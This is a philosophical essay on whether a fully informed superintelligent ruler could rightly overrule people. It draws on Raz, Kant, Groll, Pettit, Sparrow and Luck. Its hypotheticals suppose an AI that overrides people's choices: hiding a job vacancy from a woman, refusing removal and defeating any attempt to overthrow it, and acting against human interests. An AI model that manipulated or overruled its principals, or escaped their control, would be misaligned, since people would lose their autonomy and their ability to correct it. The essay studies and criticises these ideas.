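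Raz allows an exception for clear mistakes, which are not necessarily large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anybody can see that the answer is wrong, even though it may be off by less than one. Another answer could be off by thousands, and nobody would notice without redoing the sum. People can correct clear mistakes without giving up the benefit of following an authority. But a fully informed ruler would make no mistakes, at least about happiness, so every departure from its advice would reduce happiness.

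For Raz, a ruler has legitimate authority only if it is better than its subjects at following the reasons that apply to them, and only in matters where following those reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. He sets out the second condition in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Without it, the fully informed ruler would have authority over nearly everything.

### A dose of warfarin

Warfarin prevents blood clots. Too little can leave a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can make her bleed to death. The right dose may be ten times higher for one person than for another, depending on their genes, diet and the other drugs they take. Suppose a ruler knows that a patient needs 4 milligrams a day, but the patient has a feeling that 7 would be better.

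She already has strong reasons to avoid strokes and bleeding, and she will act on those reasons better by taking 4 milligrams than by trusting her feeling. Compromising on 5.5 would be foolish. She also loses almost nothing by letting someone else set the dose, because hardly anyone considers working out their own warfarin dose part of running their own life. Both of Raz's conditions hold, so the ruler's directive binds her.

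A human government's authority varies with the person and the subject. Raz points out that an expert pharmacologist may not be under the government's authority on drug safety, since she would do no better by following its rules than by using her own judgment, though it may have authority over her on other matters. A superintelligence that knew more pharmacology than every pharmacologist would have authority over all of them on that subject. Its authority in technical matters would be wider than any government has ever had.

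What dose of warfarin to take is a different question from whether to take it at all. A patient might prefer a higher risk of stroke to years of blood tests and worry about bruises. The ruler may know which choice would make her happier, but she has a much better claim to make it herself, because it is about what sort of risk she wants to live with. Plato's doctor decides both questions, and the comparison with medicine looks stronger than it is because people think only of the dose.

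### A husband

Now suppose the woman has to choose between two men who want to marry her. The ruler knows she would be happier with Daniel, but she prefers Mark. If happiness is what counts, she would do better by obeying the ruler, so Raz's first condition may hold.

His second condition almost certainly doesn't hold. Whether she marries Daniel will affect her daily life, including where she lives, whether she has children and what she cares about. Daniel presumably also wants a wife who chose him, and he won't have one if she marries him because the ruler ordered it. The warfarin case is different because the drug works equally well whoever chooses the dose.

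Many women let their parents choose a husband for them, and many of them are content, but this doesn't show that their parents have authority over the matter in Raz's sense. A woman who would rather leave the choice to her parents, and could refuse, has made a decision about how to marry. She could leave the choice to a superintelligence in the same way, but her decision would not give it a right to choose for other women.

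The limit is less certain to hold when a wrong decision would be disastrous. If Mark has murdered two previous wives, it might be more important that she avoid marrying him than that she choose freely. In practice the ruler could tell her about the murders, and she would almost certainly change her mind. Raz doesn't say how bad a mistake has to be before avoiding it matters more than choosing freely. The example of the informed machine and the job offer involved a similar comparison between the value of deciding and the harm of mistakes. But Raz doesn't ask the ruler to add up her happiness, so the ruler could know how happy she would be with each man and still not know how much it matters that she chooses.

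### Whether people must be able to recognise an authority

Raz also argues that, except in special circumstances, nobody can have authority over people who have no way of finding out about it. An authority is useful because people can improve their decisions by following it. They can't do that reliably if they can't tell who has authority or what the directives are, because they might just as easily obey a fraud.

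Subjects don't have to know that the ruler knows better, so long as they could find out. Raz doesn't expect them to investigate endlessly, and how much checking is reasonable depends on what is at stake. But the ruler can't meet this requirement through its knowledge alone. It might know precisely what everyone should do and still lack authority because its subjects could not reliably tell that it knew.

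*Authority and Reasons* (2010) raises a further doubt about whether Raz has explained authority at all. Stephen Darwall argues there that someone may have excellent reasons to follow an expert's directions without the expert having any right to demand it. Suppose a financial adviser is so good that her client would always do best to follow her instructions. If he ignores them, he acts foolishly, but he doesn't wrong her, and she has no right to penalize him. On this view, even the woman who takes 7 milligrams of warfarin has only made a mistake. She has disobeyed the ruler only if it was entitled to her obedience, and its being right about the dose doesn't show that it was.

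Darwall's objection seems right about advice that affects only its recipient, but less clearly right when other people are involved. A driver who ignores a speed limit because he thinks he knows better puts pedestrians at risk, and they can certainly complain. But he owes them safe driving, and the ruler's knowledge matters because it shows what safe driving requires.

### The state as a service provider

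The blogger Scott Alexander argued in October 2026 that the state is a service provider, and that AI may run it if it does so better. On this view, government by humans is not sacred. People want safe streets, clean water and honest courts, and should get them from whoever supplies them best. Zhou reports that Alexander goes further, writing that, given a superintelligence with godlike intelligence and benevolence, all we should do is prompt it to "arrange the universe as you see fit".

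Alexander's argument is strongest where the state's work resembles choosing a dose of warfarin. Nobody's autonomy depends on whether a human decides how much chlorine to put in the water. His argument is also stronger because individual citizens already have so little control over the state. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. A woman who lost her vote would lose much less control over her life than if she could no longer choose her husband.

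But besides providing services, the state decides which ones people must pay for and what they may not do, and it locks up those who disobey. If a company repairs roads better than the council does, the council has a good reason to hire it, but the company gains no right to set taxes or to decide that the town should have railways instead. Most people would say that a superintelligence's skill is likewise a reason to give it a job, but that somebody else must still decide what the job is.

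Customers also normally judge whether a service is good, and stop paying if it isn't. A company that told them they were wrong to be dissatisfied, and carried on regardless, would no longer be a service provider in the ordinary sense. So the comparison fits an AI that runs the courts and the waterworks for as long as people want it to, but not one with the power to arrange the universe as it sees fit, unless people can still dismiss it afterwards. Philip Pettit's account of freedom concerns whether people need the power to dismiss a ruler in order to be free, even under a kind master.

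Alexander could reply that customers need the power to dismiss a provider only as protection against bad service, and would have no use for it if they knew the service would always be the best possible. That may be true of the waterworks, but elections also decide a country's goals, and many voters want a part in that decision even if the result is a bit worse. Each voter has almost no influence, but together they decide the outcome, which they would no longer do under the new arrangement. Alexander's argument belongs to a wider dispute about handover, in which humanity deliberately gives AI the power to direct its future. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees not building superintelligence as the only stable alternative to handover that isn't worse.

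### Whether people would have to obey God

A superintelligence would know less than God is supposed to, so if God's knowledge doesn't create a duty to obey, a machine's won't either. Mark Murphy defends the premise about God in *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002). Murphy, who is himself a theist, argues that none of the usual arguments for a duty to obey God succeeds, though believers and atheists mostly agree that human beings have this duty if God exists.

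Murphy understands practical authority as the ability to give people decisive reasons to act by telling them to. Knowledge alone doesn't give God this authority. If God tells a man not to board a certain ship because it will sink, the man has an excellent reason to stay on shore, but that reason is that the ship will sink, and he had it before God told him about it. Similarly, if an infallible book listed everything a person ought to do, she ought to do everything on the list, but the book would have no authority over her.

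Murphy therefore separates two claims. The first is that people ought always to do what God tells them. This may be true simply because a perfectly good and knowledgeable being would tell them to do only what they ought to do. The second is that they ought to do it because God has told them to. Only the second claim implies that God has authority, and it doesn't follow from the first.

Adding power to superior knowledge still doesn't give a right to rule. God could give people new reasons to obey by changing their circumstances, for example by threatening to punish them. But a robber with a gun also gives his victim a reason to hand over money, and he has no right to it.

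Coordination is a harder case for this argument. Before anyone chooses a side of the road to drive on, there is no fact about which side is correct. If a ruler says "left", people gain a reason to drive on the left because they expect one another to follow the announcement. A coin toss that everyone watched would have worked just as well, so the ruler doesn't get this kind of authority from knowing better.

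Murphy thinks people have decisive reason to put themselves under God's authority by letting God's decisions take the place of their own. But they are under that authority only if they do this. Someone who refuses is making a serious mistake, but she isn't disobeying God, because she hasn't yet put herself under God's authority.

Estlund's own theory of authority, however, could support a right to rule based on superior knowledge. He imagines the aftermath of a plane crash, in which a flight attendant who knows what to do orders a passenger to help with the injured. The passenger says that he never agreed to take orders from her. Estlund thinks it would be wrong for him to refuse consent, and that a wrongful refusal doesn't free him from her authority. If it were equally wrong to refuse consent to a fully informed ruler, people would be bound to obey it whether or not they had consented.

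But the passenger's refusal is wrong because other people are bleeding. When the woman turns down the ruler's choice of husband or job, the person most likely to suffer is the woman herself. Her refusal may be unwise, but it is hard to see whom it wrongs. So Estlund's theory could give a superintelligence authority in a pandemic, or in any other emergency where lives depend on people following its instructions, but very little authority over people for their own good.

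A ruler without this authority might still be justified in interfering. Mill's official has no right to give the man at the bridge orders, and the man has no duty to obey him, but Mill thinks the official may still grab him. A superintelligence might rarely need to give orders. If it knew that the woman would be miserable in a certain job, it could keep her from hearing about the vacancy. She would have no order to obey or disobey, but she could still have a complaint about how the ruler had treated her.

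## Whether overruling people insults them when the ruler is right

The woman who never heard about the vacancy has missed a job that would have made her miserable. If she found out what the ruler had done, she might agree that the job was wrong for her and still be furious. She would probably say that the ruler had treated her like a child, which is a complaint about dignity. Philosophers explain this complaint in several ways, some of which work only against rulers who underestimate their subjects.

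### Kant and the kind father

In his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, Kant imagines a government that cares for its subjects as a father cares for his children. They would have to wait for the head of state to judge how they ought to be happy, and only his kindness would make him want them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism", even if the ruler is benevolent, because it leaves people with no rights.

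Kant ranks a kind government below a cruel one because he is asking how much of people's freedom a government takes away. A ruler who wants his subjects to be happy has a reason to care whom they marry and what they read, while a king who only wants taxes may not.

Some of Kant's argument depends on the ruler's ignorance. He says people disagree about what happiness is and keep changing their minds, so nobody can base a general law on it. A superintelligence wouldn't need a general law. But Kant also thinks the purpose of law is to make each person's freedom compatible with everyone else's, and that within those limits people may look for happiness in their own way. This principle doesn't depend on what the ruler knows. It also doesn't depend on how clever the subjects are, since Kant says equality before the law is compatible with great inequality in wealth, strength and mental ability.

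His objection leaves plenty of coercion in place, however. He thinks subjects must obey a law even if it will probably make them less happy, and must pay taxes for a war they consider unnecessary. So a superintelligence that banned motorcycles to keep hospital beds free would not be a paternal despot, but one that imposed the same ban for the riders' sake would be. (It might be a despot anyway. As *Despotism*, an entry in a Kant lexicon, points out, he also uses the word for any government in which the same person makes the laws and carries them out.)

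Kant also extended equality to fewer people than his language suggests. He thought women should not have the vote. He also excluded servants and labourers because they depended on others for their living, though he admitted that it was hard to define who counts as his own master. By that standard, people who depended on a superintelligence for everything might not count as their own masters either.

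### Steering people without orders

A ruler can also overrule people without giving orders. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin (1969) argues that manipulating people towards goals that only the manipulator can see degrades them, because it treats them as objects without wills of their own. The ruler did this to the woman when it hid the vacancy from her.

Berlin grants that the manipulator sees the goal, so he doesn't accuse the manipulator of making a mistake. Spisiak (2023) traces Berlin's politics to a determination to treat people as individuals capable of choice. The woman is capable of choosing a job, even if she would choose the wrong one. A nurse who hides a sedative in a delirious man's food might not be degrading him, because he can't respond to reasons at the time. The woman could have responded to reasons, so the ruler could have told her what it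 knew about the job.

Even Berlin did not think this kind of objection is always decisive. In an interview, he said that people need other goods besides freedom, such as security and peace, and that somebody must provide these "apart from the question of whether they want them or not".

### A low opinion of someone's judgment

*What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (Fox, 2019) describes two accounts that explain the insult by what the paternalist thinks of the other person. For Seana Shiffrin, a paternalist substitutes her judgment for someone else's on a matter that is his to control, because she thinks hers is better. For Jonathan Quong, a paternalist tries to benefit someone because she thinks he would manage badly even with the relevant information.

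In Fox's example, Angus is trying to quit smoking but tends to give in when he sees his favourite brand. His brother Malcolm goes round the local shops first thing every morning and buys all of it. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights, and Angus will be freer than before if the plan works, but Malcolm has treated him like a child instead of talking to him.

Malcolm's opinion that Angus would give in could be insulting even if it's true, just as a wedding guest can insult the groom by truthfully announcing that he can't sing. But a singing teacher who tells the groom the same thing in a lesson doesn't insult him, and chess players aren't insulted when a computer rates their moves as mistakes, so the insult must come from something besides the low opinion. If paternalism were insulting only because it underestimated people, a fully informed ruler would never insult anyone. It would know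 exactly how good the woman was at choosing jobs, and would recognize the 90% of decisions she gets right.

Shiffrin's account covers more than a low opinion of someone, though. She says that a paternalist may fail to respect a person's capacity to judge, her capacity to act, or the propriety of her controlling what is legitimately hers. Whether her control is proper doesn't depend on how well she exercises it. In an example from *Identity Threat*, Tina is better than Ursula at choosing where Ursula should study. Ursula may concede that Tina is her "educational superior" without conceding that Tina is her moral superior, entitled to guide her choices. If Tina chooses for her anyway, Ursula can resent it and still think that Tina picked the right university.

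Fox denies that paternalism involves any special insult. He thinks people resent paternalists for failing to recognise them as agents in their own right, and others can fail in the same way without being paternalists. At a philosophy conference, for example, a woman might interrupt a man who was asking an important question badly and ask it better herself, because she cared about the question and not about him. Fox thinks acting out of care softens the insult and partly excuses a paternalist who turns out to be wrong. But he also thinks disrespect can hurt more when it comes from someone who cares about us, because it threatens the relationship. A loving ruler would therefore be less blameworthy than the Inquisitor, who despises his subjects, but the loving ruler's subjects might not find its interference any easier to bear.

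### A patient who refuses a feeding tube

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes Bob, a stroke patient who won't survive without an operation to insert a feeding tube. Bob understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but he doesn't think the operation is worth the risk and refuses it. If his doctor knows that it would be best for him, her low opinion of his decision is correct. She could then operate without insulting him, if only a mistaken opinion could be an insult. Groll assumes that everyone agrees she must not operate, although she may try to change his mind.

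Another patient, Carl, needs the same operation and also refuses it, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and benefits, and believes in conspiracies involving his doctor. Someone else has to decide for him, and may well decide against the operation because he is so opposed to it. Forcing it on him might do more harm than good, and getting his own way may be part of what is good for him, even in his condition.

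So both men may avoid the operation because they don't want it. Carl's surrogate weighs his wishes along with everything else that affects his good, and finds that they settle the matter. Groll calls a will that settles the matter this way "substantially decisive". Bob's will is "structurally decisive", which means that once he refuses, what is good for him has no place in his doctor's deliberation. If she told him that she had weighed everything and decided against the operation because he didn't want it, he could reasonably reply that it had never been her decision.

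This is a problem for the ruler that lets people choose because choosing is part of a good life, since it treats everybody as the surrogate treats Carl. It might defer to Bob every time, but only after working out that deferring was best for him. In the example of the job abroad, the ruler would still be calculating what was best for the woman, however large a value $v$ it added to her other gains and losses for deciding for herself.

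Van Oosterum counts Groll among several philosophers who borrow Raz's idea that some reasons exclude others from consideration. Groll uses the idea against the expert, arguing that Bob's refusal replaces the assessment of a doctor who knows better.

### The daughter and the broccoli

In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Stephen Darwall (2006) imagines a middle-aged woman staying with her parents, who keep urging her to eat her broccoli after she has told them to stop. He supposes that they have considered how much making her own decisions matters to her well-being, and have still concluded that she would be better off eating the broccoli. He says they would almost certainly be wrong about that, but that their urging is objectionable either way, mainly because they don't recognise her authority to demand that they leave the choice to her.

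A daughter whose parents insist that she eat broccoli could try to stop them by proving that she would be better off if they left her alone. That would give anyone who cared about her a reason to leave her alone, whether or not she was entitled to tell her parents what to do. Or she could simply tell them to stop. Her demand gives them a further reason, which exists only because she has the standing to make it, and if they ignore her, they owe her an apology. A fully informed ruler would win every argument about whether broccoli was good for her, but being right about that wouldn't remove the reason her demand gives.

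Darwall's view also applies to the ruler that pulls a man back from a bridge to maximize his autonomy. He asks whether someone should interfere with one person if doing so would shock somebody else into not interfering with another. If autonomy were only a good to promote, it wouldn't matter which of the two people suffered the interference. On Darwall's view, the right to autonomy forbids each agent to interfere, so preventing somebody else from doing the same thing isn't enough to permit it.

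### Why the right might survive a true judgment

Neither Bob nor the daughter has to be good at deciding. But why should people have a right to make a decision that somebody else would make better? Groll calls this a "hard question" and leaves it open, though he compares two possible accounts of when paternalism is wrong.

On the simpler account, an adult whose will is intact has authority over his own good, so it is wrong to act for his good without treating his decision as final. Groll tests this with two employers. Eleanor bans trans fats from the company cafeteria for her employees' good, although they have unanimously opposed the ban. Zella introduces the same ban because her employees have petitioned for it and she agrees that it would be good for them. Neither thinks she needs her employees' permission. The simpler account therefore implies that both women act wrongly, but only Eleanor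 seems to. Groll suggests that Eleanor goes wrong because she acts on the belief, which Zella doesn't hold, that her employees are failing to use their judgment well.

This second account condemns Eleanor even if her belief is true. It would also condemn a fully informed ruler nearly every time it overruled people, since it would be acting on the belief that those people were about to choose badly. But the account doesn't explain why acting on a true belief should be disrespectful.

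The simpler account may claim too much. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) attributes to Groll the view that a competent adult has a right to be the only one who acts solely for his own good, and denies that there is any such right. Taken literally, this right would forbid a neighbour to clear the snow from Bob's path as a kindness. Groll could reply, as he does about presents, that friends and neighbours usually have tacit permission. In any case, Bob needs only the narrower right to decide whether a surgeon operates on him.

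Joel Feinberg tries to explain where such a right comes from. He thinks each person is sovereign over his own life, much as a nation is sovereign over its territory. Because the life "belongs to him and to no one else", he may decide what to do with it, for better or worse, as long as he doesn't wrong others. Arneson discusses the comparison with nations in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. If Mexico based its economic policy on a demonstrably false theory, nobody would think the United States could send in troops to correct it. Ownership works similarly, since a man keeps his right to his garden even if a neighbour would grow better vegetables there.

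But Feinberg protects a choice only if it is voluntary enough, and he requires more voluntariness when the risk is greater or the harm is harder to reverse. Mistakes of fact can make a choice involuntary. If a man is about to season his dinner with white poison because he thinks it is salt, anyone may stop him. A ruler that knows all the facts could therefore intervene often, because most bad decisions involve some fact that the person has missed. The woman didn't know that she would be miserable in the job abroad. If that kind of ignorance counts, the ruler could manage most of her life on soft paternalist grounds.

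As at Mill's bridge, though, the ruler could usually just tell her. If she didn't believe the ruler, she would still have heard the evidence and made up her own mind, unlike someone who reaches for the wrong shaker. Bob's case is clearer because he accepts everything the doctor has told him about the operation but disagrees about whether the risk is worth taking.

Feinberg's view is harder to accept when the harm comes decades after the choice. Arneson describes young people who start smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older smokers tend to regret it. Feinberg lets the young decide, because he thinks a person's present self has authority over her future. A ruler might know that a woman who started smoking at twenty would bitterly regret it at sixty. Her sixty-year-old self has no say yet, and it isn't obvious why respecting her should mean respecting only her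 twenty-year-old self.

### The case for overruling people

Defenders of paternalism say that respecting people includes caring how their lives go. Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make people save more and limit how much they can borrow. She thinks most people already want to be healthy and solvent but are bad at choosing the means, because the same biases affect everyone's thinking. In her view, these laws would help people get what they want. She doesn't think it is disrespectful to treat people as the imperfect reasoners they are, or that autonomy is valuable enough to justify leaving them to their mistakes.

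Cohen, reviewing Jason Hanna's 2018 book *In Our Best Interest*, finds Hanna's case for paternalism "immensely compelling" but incomplete. Hanna argues that advancing someone's interests is always a reason to interfere with her, and that interfering is permissible if it is best for her overall and wrongs nobody else. He points out that hardly anyone now feels insulted by seat-belt laws, if anyone ever did. Universities make adult students hand in drafts of their papers because they doubt that the students would otherwise plan sensibly. The law also assumes that some people will behave unjustly unless it deters them, and few of us feel insulted by that.

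These examples are strong evidence against the idea that acting on a low opinion of people is always an insult, but weaker evidence against Feinberg and Groll. A law against theft may reflect a low opinion of people's honesty, but a thief never had the right to decide what happens to his neighbour's bicycle. The students chose to take the course and can drop it. Seat belt laws may not feel insulting simply because people have got used to them. The Inquisitor's subjects wouldn't feel insulted either, but that hardly shows he respects them.

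In 1980 Arneson defended a nearly complete ban on paternalism, an attempt he later described as not very successful. He now argues that any right may be infringed if respecting it would have bad enough consequences. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates almost every choice both infringe the right against paternalism, but the seat-belt law hardly interferes with anyone's control over his life. Arneson thinks it is fanatical to refuse a small infringement that would do someone an enormous amount of good.

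Arneson's most difficult case for Feinberg is a young man named Tom, who wants to kill himself after a disappointment, such as someone else adopting the rabbit he wanted. Tom isn't mentally ill, and he knows he would get over it. By Feinberg's standard, his choice may be voluntary enough that it would be wrong to force him to stay alive. Arneson thinks a theory that implies this is badly wrong. He compares a person to a trustee with a duty not to waste the life he has. Coercion might be justified if someone falls far enough short of that duty.

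Most people would stop Tom, and they would be right to, because respecting him doesn't require letting him die over a rabbit. But this shows only that his right can be outweighed, and that it takes something as serious as his death to outweigh it. The woman has less at stake. The job abroad would make her unhappy, but she could leave it. Bob's case is harder because he may die too. But unlike Tom, he isn't acting on a disappointment that he knows will pass, and forcing the tube on him means cutting into his body.

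Even if people are trustees of their lives, it doesn't follow that a better-informed ruler may take over. A trustee who manages a fund tolerably well doesn't lose control of it just because somebody else would get a higher return. Arneson himself thinks coercion is wrong when a person comes reasonably close to making something worthwhile of his life, so his theory would not let a superintelligence correct every mistake it noticed.

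Arneson also argues from fairness. Some people are bad at making choices through no fault of their own, and so tend to have worse lives. A ban on paternalism suits people who choose well and leaves the others to suffer, so Arneson calls it "an ideology of the good choosers". This is a serious point against anyone who thinks that freedom from interference is equally good for everybody. Advice would help some of the bad choosers, but Arneson is concerned with those who wouldn't take it.

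Cohen replies to Hanna that some people reasonably want the freedom to fail. A smoker might prefer being free to smoke and suffer the consequences to being stopped for her own good. The ruler could count this preference among the smoker's interests and give it a lot of weight. But that would treat her will as only substantially decisive, whereas Cohen's smoker thinks that benefits she hasn't consented to shouldn't count at all when others decide what they may do to her.

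### Adults as children

A superintelligence might defend itself by pointing out that parents overrule their children. A mother who has her four-year-old vaccinated while he screams doesn't insult him. The difference in ability between an adult and a superintelligence could be far greater than that between the boy and his mother.

But a mother has authority over her four-year-old because he can't yet understand what measles might do to him, or compare a moment's pain with an illness next year. Her authority doesn't come from the difference between her ability and his. A brilliant physicist has no more authority over her children than a bricklayer has over his, and if the bricklayer's daughter grows up to be much cleverer than he is, she doesn't acquire the right to choose his job. Bob can understand what will happen without the tube, and the presence of a superintelligence wouldn't change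 that.

Groll says that overruling Carl isn't disrespectful because Carl lacks the capacity for sound judgment, whereas Bob has it and fails to use it. A superintelligent ruler might use this theory to argue that, by its standards, everyone lacks that capacity. But for Groll, what matters is whether a person is competent to make a particular decision. Carl isn't competent to decide about his operation because he doesn't grasp its risks and benefits, and that would be true even if his doctor had poor judgment.

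There may be decisions that no human could understand well enough to make, such as how to adjust ten thousand interacting genes. For these we might all be in Carl's position, and a superintelligence could decide without insulting anyone, though like Carl's surrogate it should still take account of what we wanted. People often choose a husband or a job badly, but they understand what they are choosing between, so they are not in Carl's position.

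Somebody might still ask why the standard of competence should be one that most adults happen to meet. If its purpose is to protect people from harm, it should rise once a safer decision-maker is available. A city might reasonably ban human driving once machines drive much better, but that ban would mainly protect other people on the road, while Bob's refusal mainly endangers Bob. If the purpose of the standard is to identify the decisions that are really a person's own, a better decision-maker is no reason to raise it. A hard paternalist will prefer the first purpose, but then he has to accept that every improvement in AI could make more adults incompetent to run their lives, even if they hadn't changed.

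Children also grow up. Darwall notes that parents sometimes treat a child as having authority that she doesn't have yet, because this helps her to acquire it. A ruler whose subjects will never catch up has no future authority to prepare them for, so it would be treating them as children for their whole lives.

### A ruler that ranks everyone alike

The Inquisitor is offensive largely because he is a man like the people he rules, yet claims a higher status. Quong's complaint is partly the same, since he objects that a paternalist treats the other person as having a lower status than his own. A superintelligence could judge cardinals and peasants equally unfit to run their own lives, which would give none of them a reason to look down on their neighbours.

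So the objection from human equality is much weaker when the ruler isn't human. Learning that a machine would run your life better than you do may not be humiliating in the way that learning this about your brother-in-law is, because the machine would do better than anybody. Arneson, an atheist, suggests something similar about God. He thinks that if a perfectly good and loving God existed, it would be neither wrong nor demeaning for people to regard themselves as her vassals.

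However, the ruler would find it hard to keep treating everyone alike, because if it interfered only to prevent serious mistakes, it would interfere much more with some people than with others. Suppose it let one sister manage her own money but took over the other's. *Paternalistic Discrimination* argues that treating only some people paternalistically wrongs them in an additional way, even if it makes them better off, because it denies them a power over their own affairs that others have. The second sister would have this complaint even if the ruler was right about both of them.

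The ruler could avoid this by managing both sisters' money, but then it would overrule the first sister without benefiting her. Arneson's argument from fairness makes the difficulty worse. He favors paternalism because it would help bad choosers most, but the more precisely the ruler targets its help at them, the more unequally it treats people.

Human beings may also be responsible for putting the ruler in charge. If a company or a government gave a superintelligence power over people who had not agreed to it, its staff would have decided who should run other people's lives. They would be claiming the kind of superiority over others that the Inquisitor claims, and the machine's impartiality would not excuse them.

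Most of the objections that still apply when a ruler judges someone's ability correctly also apply when the ruler is a superintelligence. Feinberg's claim that Bob's life belongs to Bob doesn't depend on whether a doctor or a machine wants to overrule him. Darwall holds that people have the authority to make demands because they are free and rational agents, not because they are human. If a superintelligence can understand and act on the woman's demand that it stop managing her career, she can address that demand to it, as the daughter does to her parents.

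If the machine isn't an agent of that kind, feeling insulted by it may make no more sense than feeling insulted by a locked door, though she could still complain to whoever put the machine in charge. If it is, she can blame it and demand an apology, as Darwall thinks she is entitled to do, and it may apologise. Whether it then has to stop overruling her depends on what power she and everyone else have over it.

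## Whether a kind ruler who cannot be removed leaves people free

After the woman complained about the vacancy, a kind superintelligence might promise never to interfere with her career again, and keep its promise. She could then take any job she liked. But if it could break the promise whenever it wanted and nobody could stop it, she would be choosing her own job only because it let her. An old tradition in political thought holds that this alone would make her unfree.

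### Freedom as having no master

Philosophers call the tradition republican, after the Roman republic. The Romans thought that a slave with an indulgent master was still a slave. Philip Pettit (2024) builds a modern theory on this idea in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, where he holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. A person is dominated when they are subject to a power that can interfere in their choices and that they do not control, even if it never interferes.

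In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Philip Pettit says that one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is otherwise in a position to make. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, and misleading someone about it. Hiding the vacancy therefore counts as interference, even though the ruler gave no orders.

A power is "arbitrary" in this sense if its holder can choose whether to use it, and nothing forces the holder to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, stresses that the word describes how unchecked a power is, not how badly anyone uses it. The fully informed ruler might have an excellent reason for everything it does, and because it knows what people think their interests are, it might follow their opinions every time. Its power is still arbitrary because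 nothing forces it to follow them.

Berlin compared freedom to open doors. He thought a locked door makes a person less free even if she doesn't want to go through it, because otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit agrees, but adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut the doors at will. His examples include a wife whose husband has legal powers she lacks, and an employee whose boss can fire her at any time. The husband may be kind and may even wish he didn't have those powers, but his wife can do as she likes only while he stays kind.

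Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking one's mind, moving house and changing jobs. As a rough test, he says people have enough protection for these liberties if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The reason has to come from somebody's power to interfere, so a person who looks away only out of shyness is still free. A slave who is brave enough to stare back at his master is unfree because the master still has that power. A person can also be unfree without knowing it, and find out only years later that someone had this power over her.

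Governments interfere with everyone, for example by taxing them, so Pettit has to explain how anyone can be free under one. He answers that a government doesn't dominate people who control it together and on equal terms. This control requires elections and the ability to contest the government's decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. Suppose a government decides to build a prison next to a man's house. He may hate the decision, but if he shares control of the system equally with everyone else, he can put it down to bad luck rather than a hostile or indifferent master. Contestation matters because it forces the government to take account of people's interests. A government that did so only because it wanted to would still dominate them, as the kind husband dominates his wife.

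### Sparrow's argument about pets

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this would be a disaster even if they were good owners. A dog that roams the house freely does so only because its owner allows it. Making a superintelligence friendly would not stop it from dominating humanity, so Sparrow thinks anyone who expects research to produce one has a strong reason to want that research to stop.

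Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only to serve people's interests. Such interference is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

The machine could also ask people what they want and then carry it out. Sparrow thinks this would help, but not enough, because power has to be "hostage to reason". The ruler must justify itself in terms that people accept, and they must be able to restrain it if they are not convinced. People can overthrow a government as a last resort. A superintelligence could presumably defeat any such attempt, so it would listen to people only as long as it chose to. Neth's assistant is a small example, since it may ask Alice about the hotel and then book it whatever she says.

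The hardest objection for Sparrow to answer is that engineers might build the machine so that it could never want to harm us. He doubts that they could do this to a superintelligence, or that something with such fixed desires would count as an agent. He also warns that a machine with fixed motives might have a fixed and mistaken idea of our interests. He says that even if it never wanted to harm us, we would still be at its mercy, because it could harm us if it wanted to.

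This last answer is less convincing than the others. A kind owner can fall ill or lose his temper, but if nothing could ever make the machine want to harm anyone, "if it wanted to" describes something that can't happen. Sparrow admits the case pushes republican intuitions "to their limits". A republican could do better by asking who can change the machine's motives. Pettit says people must be able to amend the arrangements through which they control their government. If nobody could amend the machine's motives, later generations would live under the decisions of the engineers who installed those motives, even if the decisions were good.

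A machine that could never want to hurt the woman might still hide vacancies from her because it thought it was helping. Sparrow writes mostly about the danger that a superintelligence might turn on us, but under Pettit's theory, help that people cannot control is wrong too.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps:

1. People should want freedom.
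2. If so, they should also want to have no master.
3. Anyone who should want to have no master should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.
4. So people should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.

The third step relies on the claim that even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices. Luck replaces the superintelligence with God, understood as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and finds that Sparrow's answers apply equally well. If God interfered only for our good, we would still have no control over his interference. God might consult us, but we could never overthrow him. He can't want to do wrong, but few people conclude that he isn't an agent. Nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts the argument about superintelligence should also hope that there is no God.

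The philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he didn't want there to be a God, could accept Luck's conclusion without embarrassment. But many people, including some who don't believe in God, would like there to be one, and they need to say which step of Luck's argument is wrong. Agreeing with Murphy that God has no automatic right to our obedience won't help them, because a being can dominate people without having any right to rule them.

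Luck rejects the first step. He thinks we should want to be as free as possible, but not so free that nobody could overrule us for the right reasons. He calls this being "optimally free". A good ruler would leave people alone unless the good it did by interfering outweighed the loss of freedom. For instance, it would stop a father from burning his child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

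The disagreement is partly about what "domination" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an unjust or illegitimate form of power, which would mean it can never be justified. Pettit's definition only describes who controls what, so Luck can ask whether domination is sometimes justified.

### Two futures and a family

Luck's main example compares two possible futures. In the first, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence that can't act against human interests. People use it to transform themselves, and they grow decadent and afraid of the rest of the galaxy. To protect their luxury, they attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one, and in time they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. The second future is the same, except that the superintelligence can act against human interests when it should, and it stops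 the attack before it begins.

The second future is clearly better. But humanity in this story is about to harm others, and even Mill would let somebody stop it. He wouldn't call that paternalism, because the machine isn't acting for humanity's own good. So the example gives a ruler no reason to overrule the woman about her job. Luck says only that we should want as much paternalism as is justified, and leaves open how much that is.

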